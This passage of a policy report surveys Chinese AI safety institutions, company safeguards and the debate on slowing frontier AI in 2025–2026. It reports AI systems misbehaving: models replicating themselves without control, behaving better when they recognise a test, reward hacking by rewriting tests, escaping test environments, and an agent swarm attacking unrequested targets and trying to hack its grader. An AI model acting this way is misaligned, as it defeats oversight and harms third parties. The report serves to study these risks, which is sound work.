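To place a model, testers consider where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. In 2025 the laboratory examined seven risks, including collusion, in which several AI systems work together in harmful ways. Its main results for the other six are below.

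| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical misuse | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |

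No model reached a red zone. The result for biological and chemical misuse is the most worrying, because the laboratory was admitting it could not show that most models were safe enough for routine release.

A second paper from the laboratory, published that September, makes the green results on self-replication less reassuring. The researchers put 21 models in situations where copying themselves would be useful, such as a sudden surge in demand or a cut in their computing resources. They checked whether each model decided to copy itself, succeeded in doing so and then verified that the copy had served its purpose. According to Concordia AI, more than half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". Both findings can be right, because a model's rating may depend on whether testers order it to copy itself or wait to see whether it does so unprompted. A government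 that relied on only one of these tests could therefore get a very different impression of the risk depending on which it chose.

In 2026 the laboratory added 17 complex hacking scenarios to its tests and found reasoning models much more persuasive than earlier ones. It also found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its training data was bad. That is a practical problem for any company that trains on text from the open internet. Another experiment examined how agents that gradually add to their own memory and tools can develop unsafe behaviour that nobody intended.

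The laboratory has done more than most developers worldwide to specify when work should stop. The weakness is that it sets the lines and runs the tests while also building its own models, including SafeWork-R1, which it trained to demonstrate the 45-degree law. A red result would not require anyone outside the laboratory to act, though Zhou could use his post at TC260 to turn parts of the framework into official standards.

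### Two institutes in Beijing

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was founded in 2018 and has the support of the science ministry and the city government. In 2019 it published the Beijing AI Principles with leading universities and companies, an early Chinese statement that developers should control the risks of their work. In 2021 it released Wu Dao 2.0, then one of the largest models in the world. Private companies have since overtaken it in building models. Its influence on safety now comes largely from its annual conference, where Chinese researchers can hear foreign scientists such as Max Tegmark argue for AI safety in person.

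The United States made this role harder in March 2025 by adding BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it. The people Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai in 2026 had largely stopped complaining about tariffs and objected mainly to export controls and such listings. The goodwill gesture they requested most often was removal from the list. The listing is also awkward for American scientists, because one of their most natural partners on safety may be an organisation that their own government treats as a security concern.

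Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is smaller and more narrowly devoted to safety. Although Zeng is best known for his warnings about extinction, the institute also does ordinary technical research. In August 2025 it published a method for repairing models that have lost some safeguards through fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. The researchers locate the small parts of the model that matter most for safety and correct them without retraining. The method is useful to companies that adapt open models, even if they don't share Zeng's fears about extinction.

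### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, a former investment banker at J.P. Morgan, founded and runs Concordia AI. He is also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in Oxford, and used to advise the Partnership on AI, an American nonprofit, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise. Chinese national law has no such legal form, so organisations that use the label must register as something else, usually a company or a nonprofit.

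Much of its work is explaining China to foreigners. It publishes a newsletter and the yearly report in English, and Tse handed out the report's first edition at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Staff then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Brookings, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. The organisation has since written a similar report on Singapore. In 2025 it hosted a delegation at its Beijing office from a forum on AI and security launched by the United Nations.

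Concordia AI also brings foreigners to China. In July 2024 it hosted a forum on frontier AI safety at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, and its staff attended the opening ceremony, where Premier Li Qiang spoke (Concordia AI, 2024). Its 2026 WAIC forum brought together Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who discussed open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI.

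The second topic, AI that improves itself, shows how much the discussion in China has changed. In an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse said the Chinese AI community cared less than Americans did about an intelligence explosion and more about practical applications. That may still be true of most engineers, but by the summer of 2026 an independent group could put the topic on the programme of a state-backed conference and discuss it there with Zhou.

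### The risk monitor

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a public website, in late 2025. The platform began with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI wanted to supply what was missing from developers' reports on their own models, which follow no common standard, and from one-off outside tests.

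In each area, the platform gives every model a capability score, which reflects how well it does on potentially dangerous tasks, and a safety score, which reflects how reliably it refuses or otherwise behaves well. The risk index combines the two, rising with capability and falling with safety. As a simplified example, suppose that risk is a model's hacking score multiplied by the share of malicious requests it helps with. A model that scores 20 and helps with half of these requests has a risk of 10. If its successor scores 60 and helps with only 30%, the risk rises to 18 despite the better safeguards.

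Concordia AI published two results in 2026 that seem to conflict. In May, it reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety in relation to loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of its platform at WAIC in July, and in August it announced that the risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Risk can rise even as safeguards improve if capabilities grow fast enough. Some of the increase may also reflect changes in the platform, since a new version with harder tests can separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

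The difference between misuse and loss of control is also plausible because developers know how to train a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent, but have no equally reliable way to train it to be honest about its own behaviour. Customers and regulators will notice if a model fails to refuse such a request, while few customers ask for this kind of honesty.

An index like this is useful for comparing models that took the same tests. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcast's American host, Nathan Labenz, used the platform's scores for 47 models to examine the common claim that Chinese models are less safe. He concluded that the leading American models do have stronger safeguards, but that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the difference. Without those two companies, American and Chinese models look much alike. An average for each country would have hidden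 this. The platform also names the models it tests, which CAICT usually does not do.

The index doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Its scale is arbitrary, so a score three times as high doesn't mean three times the danger. It also doesn't account for how many people want to misuse a model or what else they would need to succeed. For open-weight models, the safety score covers only the version the developer released. The scores for loss of control call for the most caution, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Safety in that area could therefore be declining even if the scores stay flat.

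### Why advocates give advice

AI safety advocates in China find it difficult to set up a nonprofit, raise money from wealthy donors around the world or campaign against a company or a bill, as advocates in other countries can.

A foreign nonprofit has two legal ways to work in China. It can register a representative office, which requires an official Chinese body as its sponsor and police approval. Or it can file a temporary activity through a Chinese partner, which must handle the money through its own bank account and keep separate books for it. According to EconoTimes, an organisation that does neither may not pay others to carry out activities on its behalf. An American foundation therefore can't simply send a grant to a researcher in Shanghai, as it might to one in London.

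Chinese nonprofits generally need an official sponsor. A ministry or university that sponsors a group can expect to share the blame if the group causes trouble, so it has reason to prefer cautious groups. Since a 2023 amendment, the Charity Law has also stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. A group can avoid needing a sponsor by registering as a company, but it then has to find paying customers, and few people will pay for warnings that AI might be dangerous.

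Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and few established full-time jobs. Much more money goes to Chinese philanthropy as a whole. Tsinghua University and the research firm Yishan Data estimated that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion (about $2 billion) went to scientific research. Nobody has published how much of that reached AI safety. Companies gave more than three quarters of the total. If technology companies are the obvious donors for AI safety, the groups they fund would find it hard to criticise them.

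These conditions explain fairly well who does advocacy in China and how. Professors do much of the work because they already have a salary, an institution and a legal reason to hold meetings. An independent group does best if it offers something that officials and companies can use, such as a comparison of foreign rules, test results or a meeting with foreign experts. Public campaigns would run into censorship. Corvino argues that the system favours people inside established institutions, and the figures on research groups are consistent with that.

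### Access and its price

Such groups can have influence despite their dependence. Concordia AI co-wrote a risk framework with a state-backed laboratory and sits in the TC260 working group that drafts safety standards, opportunities a protest group would be unlikely to get. It still criticises both government and industry in public. It has pointed out that official emergency guidelines barely touch on frontier risks, and it names the companies whose models do badly on its platform.

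Its tone is mild, though, and it is hard to know what it leaves out. A group that needs invitations from officials has to consider how its work will affect future invitations. Joint work with the Shanghai AI Laboratory creates a similar difficulty, because the organisation best placed to question the laboratory's red lines helped write the framework that sets them.

These groups have had a modest practical effect so far. Graylin and colleagues heard in 2026 that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority. Official documents began to discuss loss of control much more seriously that year, after advocates had long pressed the point, but incidents with real models and Xi's speech explain the change at least as well.

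The shortage of money probably does more harm than the need for tact, because tactful advice can still change a standard if someone is there to give it. Independent groups have so few paid positions that a young researcher who wants to work on safety full-time has to join a university, state laboratory or company, or leave the country. If Concordia AI lost its funding or was no longer welcome, no other independent group in China could easily take over its monitor, reports and working group seat.

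## What Chinese AI companies do about safety

The companies that build China's frontier models have the money and computing power that independent safety groups lack, but for years they told outsiders little about the dangers of their products. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes the Chinese industry's record by citing an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models.

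That record began to improve in August 2026. Over the next three months Zhipu delayed a release for further tests, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Moonshot and Tencent cut back the hacking material in their training data. Most of the evidence about these steps comes from the companies themselves, and some of the steps are still only promises.

### Two voluntary pledges

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to define when a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Concordia AI reported that three Chinese firms had signed by early 2025.

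The domestic pledge followed on 24 December 2024. Concordia AI counts 17 signatories, one more than Singer and Sheehan do, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. They promised to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test their models rigorously, including by red-teaming
- strengthen data security
- protect the software and hardware that AI runs on
- be more open and allow outside oversight
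- do research on frontier safety, especially for agents and robots

These terms put less weight on thresholds for dangerous models than the Seoul commitments do. They are also easy to meet on paper, since a company with only two safety researchers could say that it had a dedicated team.

Nobody enforces either pledge, but CAICT asked signatories of the domestic pledge to report by 15 March 2025 on how they organised their safety teams and what data they used for evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. CAICT was collecting good practice from the companies' own accounts and had no power to punish them.

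CAICT's test of coding models that July came closest to an outside check. Three companies' models did poorly at refusing malicious requests, and all three companies had signed the pledge seven months earlier.

### Six developers compared

By early December 2026 there was enough public evidence to compare six large developers.

| Company | Known safety work | What outsiders can read | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
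| Alibaba | Alignment training, attacks on its own models, content screening | A chapter on its methods from 2025 | The chapter leaves out catastrophic risks |
| ByteDance | A department for alignment and preparedness | Its remit and a recruitment post | Too new to have a record |
| DeepSeek | Research on agents that cheat; an outside assessment of V4 Pro | Research papers | Its own frontier-risk tests are reportedly unpublished |
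| Moonshot | Removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Test scores with and without the removal | The model still solves most of the hacking tasks |
| Tencent | Limited hacking data in the training of Hy4; outside tests | An 81-page system card | It is also automating AI development |
| Zhipu | Held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks | A model card with hacking scores | Its licence asks only very large firms for a security review |

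The companies have said most about cyberattacks, partly because hacking is easy to measure. An attack on a test system either works or fails. It is much harder to show that a model would not help with a biological weapon, or that it behaves honestly when nobody is testing it.

### Zhipu, Moonshot and models that can hack

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights at first. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the company said that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards before releasing the weights. It missed its announced date and published them on 28 August.

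Zhipu also published the scores behind its concern. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, up from its predecessor's 77.2 and slightly above the American models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored just under 84. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, more than double its predecessor's 24.4, but still trailed both American models.

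The delay is evidence that Zhipu will miss a deadline for safety reasons. It is less clear how much safer the model became, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the safeguards away. The licence doesn't do much to prevent this. It requires a security review only for organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This requirement affects a few giant cloud companies, and criminals who run the model on a rented server can ignore it.

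Engineers at Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, noticed that Kimi got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as they expanded post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to carry out tasks. They traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October, they removed both from the training and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

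Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal. In each test, the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. It had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The removal doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved about four in five tasks. Maier considers the effect smaller than Moonshot's presentation suggests, though he thinks other developers should report the same comparison.

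Moonshot also stated a general rule in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), saying it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Of the measures in the table, this comes closest to the thresholds that the Seoul signatories promised. But the threshold rises as closed models get better at hacking, which allows Moonshot to release more dangerous models. Moonshot defends releasing K3.1 Pro partly on the ground that it is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months.

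The rule also depends on a comparison that Moonshot makes using its own benchmark. Outside tests exist only for the previous model, Kimi K3. According to NIST, the US standards agency, American and British government testers found that K3 was well behind the best models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

Tencent followed with Hy4 on 4 November. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity data used in training to reduce the risk of misuse. Within twelve weeks, three of China's leading developers of open models had changed or delayed a release because of concerns about hacking ability.

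### ByteDance's new department

ByteDance is the first Chinese frontier developer with a separate department for safety and alignment, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), which relies on an internal email obtained by the Shanghai news site The Paper. The department, called Model-Alignment and Preparedness, belongs to Seed, the company's AI research unit. Yan Lin leads it and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that the existing Responsible AI team and some staff from the chat team will move into the department.

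Its responsibilities go well beyond content control. The staff will write specifications for how models should behave, run safety evaluations and train models to follow people's intentions. They will also work on keeping agents within the limits users have authorised, and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Seed is hiring ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, a modest number for a company of ByteDance's size. The promise of computing power could matter more. Seed says in AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) that the department will have resources comparable to those of the teams that build its frontier models. If ByteDance keeps that promise, safety researchers will be able to train and test large models themselves instead of inspecting finished ones, but outsiders can't see how a company divides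 its chips among its teams.

In August, ByteDance reportedly created a separate top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. The department grew out of a data team, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes its work as finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. There is little sign that it deals with frontier risks, despite its name.

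### Outside assessments of Tencent and DeepSeek

Seed says it will seek independent testing, and Tencent has already done so. Tencent (2026) promised at the launch of Hy4 to publish a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The 81-page card includes evaluations of frontier risks by outside testers. Thorbecke writes that no major Chinese AI company had published such evaluations before.

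DeepSeek also commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. It has reportedly run its own tests for frontier risks as well, without publishing the results. Unpublished tests can still help staff find and fix problems, but they don't help people who download the model decide how far to trust it, and other developers can't learn from them.

DeepSeek is more open about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, an agent rewarded when a program passes its tests may rewrite the tests. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents. DeepSeek has a strong commercial reason to do this work, since a coding agent that fakes its results is useless to customers. The work also matters for preventing loss of control, because a model that learns to fool its scoring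 system might also learn to fool its human supervisors.

### Alibaba's compliance system

In April 2025, Alibaba described its routine safety work in detail in a chapter of a report written with the China Electronics Standardization Institute. According to Concordia AI's summary, Alibaba first trains its models on examples that fit Chinese regulations and culture. Before release, staff attack the models on a platform that imitates real use, and another program generates attacks automatically, in several languages and over several rounds of conversation. Once a model is in service, common questions get approved answers from a library, and software screens all other questions and the model's replies to them.

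Much of this would look familiar at an American company. The library of approved answers best reflects Chinese conditions, because it lets the company control exactly what a model says on a sensitive subject. Concordia AI found that the report focused on compliance with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

Some researchers at Alibaba think about much more powerful AI. In January 2025, a group at its DAMO Academy published a method in which two strong models debate each other so that a weaker model can learn to supervise a stronger one. Supervising a stronger model is a central problem in controlling AI that is more capable than people. The chapter on Alibaba's products, published three months later, suggests that the company's official account of safety did not yet include such research.

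Less detail is available about what Alibaba has done since. Thorbecke reports that it announced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Safety may have been one reason for keeping it closed, but a company can also charge more for a model that nobody can download.

### What executives say about risk and pace

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has questioned whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to meet the risks that American companies talk about. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace", he said, so that they could "also feel the risks". He acknowledged that they needed a balance. Reuters reported the remarks, which Thorbecke (2026) quotes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

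If Xu is right that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, a company that speeds up to meet them will have little time to prepare. His argument is also out of date for hacking. In Zhipu's tests, GLM-5.3 matched leading American models at finding flaws. Huawei sells chips that Chinese companies use to train and run AI, so it would profit from a faster pace.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, seldom speaks in public, but he co-authored a recent DeepSeek paper that describes the behaviour of agents as potentially "untrustworthy". Heads of leading AI companies rarely put their names to such statements about the kind of product their industry sells. However, the statement is a technical judgement about agents, and it is weak evidence that Liang wants development to slow down.

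Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world". This puts most of the responsibility on governments and leaves Zhipu free to continue until they agree.

Tencent has described the same development as an achievement. In August 2026 it announced that a preview version of Hy4 had helped develop itself. The model proposed changes to training methods and data, ran experiments and used the results in the next round. It also improved the system that runs it, which raised throughput by 31.8%. Tencent called the process an early-stage loop of recursive self-improvement. Three months later the company published the most extensive safety document in the table.

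None of these executives has asked Chinese companies to slow down. Xu asked them to speed up, and Tang made safety conditional on an agreement that may never be reached.

### Why content rules come first

For a Chinese company, a political or regulatory mistake costs money immediately. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance withdrew features already in use to comply with the rule on AI companions. By contrast, Zhipu's concern about hacking only delayed a download by two weeks.

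The difference arises because a company can lose its registration if its chatbot insults the leadership, and the manager responsible will know within hours. By contrast, a model that might help someone build a weapon in two years causes the company no trouble today, and the harm, if it comes, will fall mostly on other people. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* notes that the CAC's tests rest partly on the party's own definitions of safety. Companies therefore already have staff, software and habits for controlling content, and it is natural for them to treat other kinds of safety as more of the same work.

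Computing power, which safety research needs a lot of, is also scarcer than in the United States because of American export controls. To measure the effect of removing hacking data, for instance, Moonshot also had to train a version with the data left in. Chips used for such comparisons cannot be used for the next model, and a start-up that falls behind may fail before it benefits from its caution.

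Some companies expect to save this effort by reusing American alignment work. Alibaba already does so to a degree. It improved a filter made by Meta and uses Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge and correct its answers against written principles. Reuse spreads good safeguards, which benefits everyone, and it is sensible as long as American companies publish what they learn.

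A developer can't block accounts or update filters once people have downloaded an open model's weights. Chinese developers of open models therefore have to build more of the protection into the training, as Moonshot and Tencent have started to do, and they can't copy all of that protection from companies that keep their models closed.

### What changed in 2026

Companies still had incentives to put off safety work at the end of 2026, but several things had made delay harder. One was that the models had improved, so dangers that had been hypothetical now showed up in the companies' own tests and were harder to ignore. Zhipu's models turned out to be better at hacking than its engineers had planned, and Moonshot's kept getting better at it as the company scaled up training.

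Companies were also selling agents that act on people's behalf, which customers need to be able to trust. During the year, developers and testers reported that agents, including some from China, had escaped from test environments or deceived people. In its recruitment post, Seed describes safety and alignment as core capabilities that will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. The post is advertising, but its argument is more likely to persuade a company than an appeal to humanity's survival, because it gives the sales department a reason to support the safety team.

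The government also put pressure on developers. After Xi's speech in July and the new framework in September, they could expect questions about loss of control from officials who had previously asked mainly about content. Export limits proposed in October were more specific. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that help find security flaws. These limits could affect Chinese companies that publish models with strong hacking skills, since they can hardly keep a published model inside China.

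Moonshot announced its curbs only a week after the draft came out, but the draft's publication probably didn't prompt them, because engineers must remove training data well before a model is finished. Moonshot may have known about the proposed limits earlier, as the commerce ministry had been consulting AI companies about them since July. It may equally have worried about hackers or its reputation with foreign users. Outsiders can't separate these motives, and which was strongest makes little difference to the model's safety.

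As far as is known, this new caution has required only small sacrifices so far. Zhipu lost two weeks, and Moonshot gave up 9.5 percentage points on a test of skills that most customers never use. Caution would be harder for a company that needed revenue and had a model that was clearly better than its rivals but too dangerous to release.

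## Whether frontier AI is dangerous enough to slow

When the heads of American AI companies called for slower progress in the autumn of 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry and several prominent Chinese scientists objected. That could look like disbelief in the dangers of advanced AI. Many Chinese experts do believe in them, though, and a few have signed calls for a pause or a ban. The case for slowing down depends on four separate claims:

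1. Advanced AI could escape human control or help people cause mass harm.
2. This could happen soon.
3. Slowing development would reduce the danger.
4. Foreign proposals to slow down are not a means of holding China back.

An expert who accepts the first claim can still oppose a slowdown by rejecting any of the other three claims, and Chinese experts have opposed one on each of these grounds.

### Loss of control and mass harm

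The first claim has the broadest support. Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin have all signed public warnings supporting it since 2023. These four have worked with foreign safety researchers for years, so agreement from people outside their circle is better evidence of broad support.

Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, warned the World AI Conference that July about AI that runs its own training, and said that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself. According to Concordia AI, he also said that faster deployment might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight and make AI systems harder to explain.

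Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks people have already lost some control of AI. In a 2022 speech he said that researchers had expected this only when robots were about as intelligent as humans, but that it had happened while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, not that machines were taking over. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons and worried more about fraud with deepfakes. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading researchers, points out that Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him some incentive to stress the problem.

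Other experts have since taken the risk of people using AI to make weapons more seriously. In March 2025, researchers at a think tank under the Ministry of Science and Technology wrote that people could use AI to design new toxins or find more effective ways to spread a pathogen. They proposed listing dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, and registering the institutions and people who work on them.

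Some scholars class the most extreme risks as a national security matter. Lu Chuanying studies international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai. In a 5 February 2025 article in *People's Tribune*, a journal run by the party's main newspaper, he argued that the national security agenda had to include existential risk and warned against using unexplainable AI in nuclear command. Two months later, according to Concordia AI, he told an audience at Alibaba that existential risk was more critical than AI's risks to national and military security.

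The classification matters because a danger to national security gets the attention of senior party officials and powerful agencies, while an ethical concern may get only a committee. A security classification could also make cooperation harder, since states tend to keep security matters secret from their rivals. Lu, however, thinks safety is still a good subject for joint work because China and the United States share an interest in preventing existential harm and in keeping advanced AI away from irresponsible groups.

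Premier Li Qiang similarly warned at the "Summer Davos" conference that the world risked "losing control" of technologies such as AI if governments regulated them too slowly, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*.

Few Chinese experts deny the first claim outright. A more common view is that AI is powerful but governable, which is how the Singapore broadcaster CNA summed up Chinese policymakers' attitude in September 2026. Others say that nobody can know yet. Fu Hongyu, a policy lead at Alibaba, described the situation in April 2026 as "common ignorance" (Edesess, 2026, *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it*). Edesess takes this ignorance as a reason to hold off on regulation, but it could also be a reason to develop AI more slowly.

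*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that the three scientists it covers are unlikely to be voicing concern mainly to make China look responsible abroad, because most of their statements were in Chinese, and many were speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. It adds that some experts may want to be seen as far-sighted, especially those who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance about it.

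### How soon the danger could arrive

Experts who agree about the danger often disagree about when it could arrive. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, predicted in 2024 that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can, and far faster. He has given a date of around 2045 since 2015. If he is right, China has two decades to prepare, and a pause now would achieve little.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group in Britain, says a related view is common among Chinese scientists. American researchers tend to imagine that AI will improve its own software in a rapid loop until it far exceeds human ability. Chinese researchers are more likely to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually from robots that learn by acting in the physical world. This would be slower, because software can run many experiments at once, while a robot that learns to handle objects has to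 wait for them to move.

Qian attributes the difference partly to each country's resources. China is short of advanced chips but has a strong robotics industry, and the reverse is true of the United States. In a passage quoted in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), she warns that both sides may therefore fail to recognise what the other is building. Her explanation should make both forecasts less convincing, since each side expects the future to depend on the resources it already has.

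Not all Chinese developers share the gradual view. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies take human-level AI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people think, though he called himself an outlier. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name artificial general intelligence as their goal, and a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to building it. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without people.

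Even if AI needs a body to match people at everything, it doesn't need one to attack a computer network or help someone design a toxin. AI could therefore become dangerous before it reaches human level, even if an expert is right that human-level AI is twenty years away.

AI's record of steady progress is also only limited reassurance. An expert interviewed for South China Morning Post's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025) thought the Chinese view of AI was more accurate because there had been "no giant-step function, at least looking historically". Less than a year later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If this continues, earlier progress is a poor guide to future progress.

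Chinese experts may also see less of the evidence. Qian told the *Wall Street Journal* that people in American laboratories may encounter more dangerous behaviour because their models are further ahead. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, discusses Qian's comment alongside Eric Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers should speed up until they can perceive the risks too. Qian supports only Xu's premise that developers who are behind see less of the risk. Chinese experts could instead learn from what American companies report, but they would have to trust companies that openly want the United States to stay ahead of China.

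### Pauses, bans and faster defences

A few Chinese scientists have accepted the third claim, that going slower would make AI safer. In 2023, Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, that asked developers to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement from the same institute that called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

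The statement is stronger than a request for a short pause because the ban has no end date, but it is narrower because it covers only superintelligence. A scientist can oppose superintelligence and still want better chatbots, medical tools and factory robots as soon as possible, so the signatures don't show that Yao or Zhang want China to slow all work on frontier AI.

Huang has since moved towards a different answer. In mid-2025 an interviewer asked him whether it was contradictory to pursue both capability and safety. He replied that people shouldn't blunt a spear because it might be too sharp, and should build stronger shields instead. He has also called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that his own academy, BAAI, has not produced much safety research.

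Amodei's essay contains the best reply to Huang. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about dangerous agents. Current models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

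Huang and Amodei both want safety research to catch up with capability. Huang would speed up the research, while Amodei would also slow the development of models. Huang's approach is more attractive if money is the main limit, because a government can spend more on safety research without slowing AI development. It works less well if researchers need time to understand each model, or if AI improves itself faster than people can study it. Zheng's warning that haste weakens oversight supports Amodei, although Zheng did not call for a slowdown.

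Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law also implies that a company whose safeguards have fallen behind its models' capabilities must either improve the safeguards quickly or hold back its next model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory similarly has a red zone in which developers should suspend work. Chinese institutions can therefore accept a slowdown that depends on test results, even where they reject one that applies to every developer.

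### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

American interest in slowing AI development had been growing for months. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to slow or pause training together, under strict conditions. In January, Amodei had argued that slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) presents his September essay as a reversal of that position.

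In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course. One was the start of recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

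He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside testers the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
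- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. It doesn't mean stopping training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him.

The parts of the essay about China were much less conciliatory, even though Amodei's third step needs China's cooperation. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He believed these measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, and that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while keeping their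 advantage.

### Beijing's answer in September 2026

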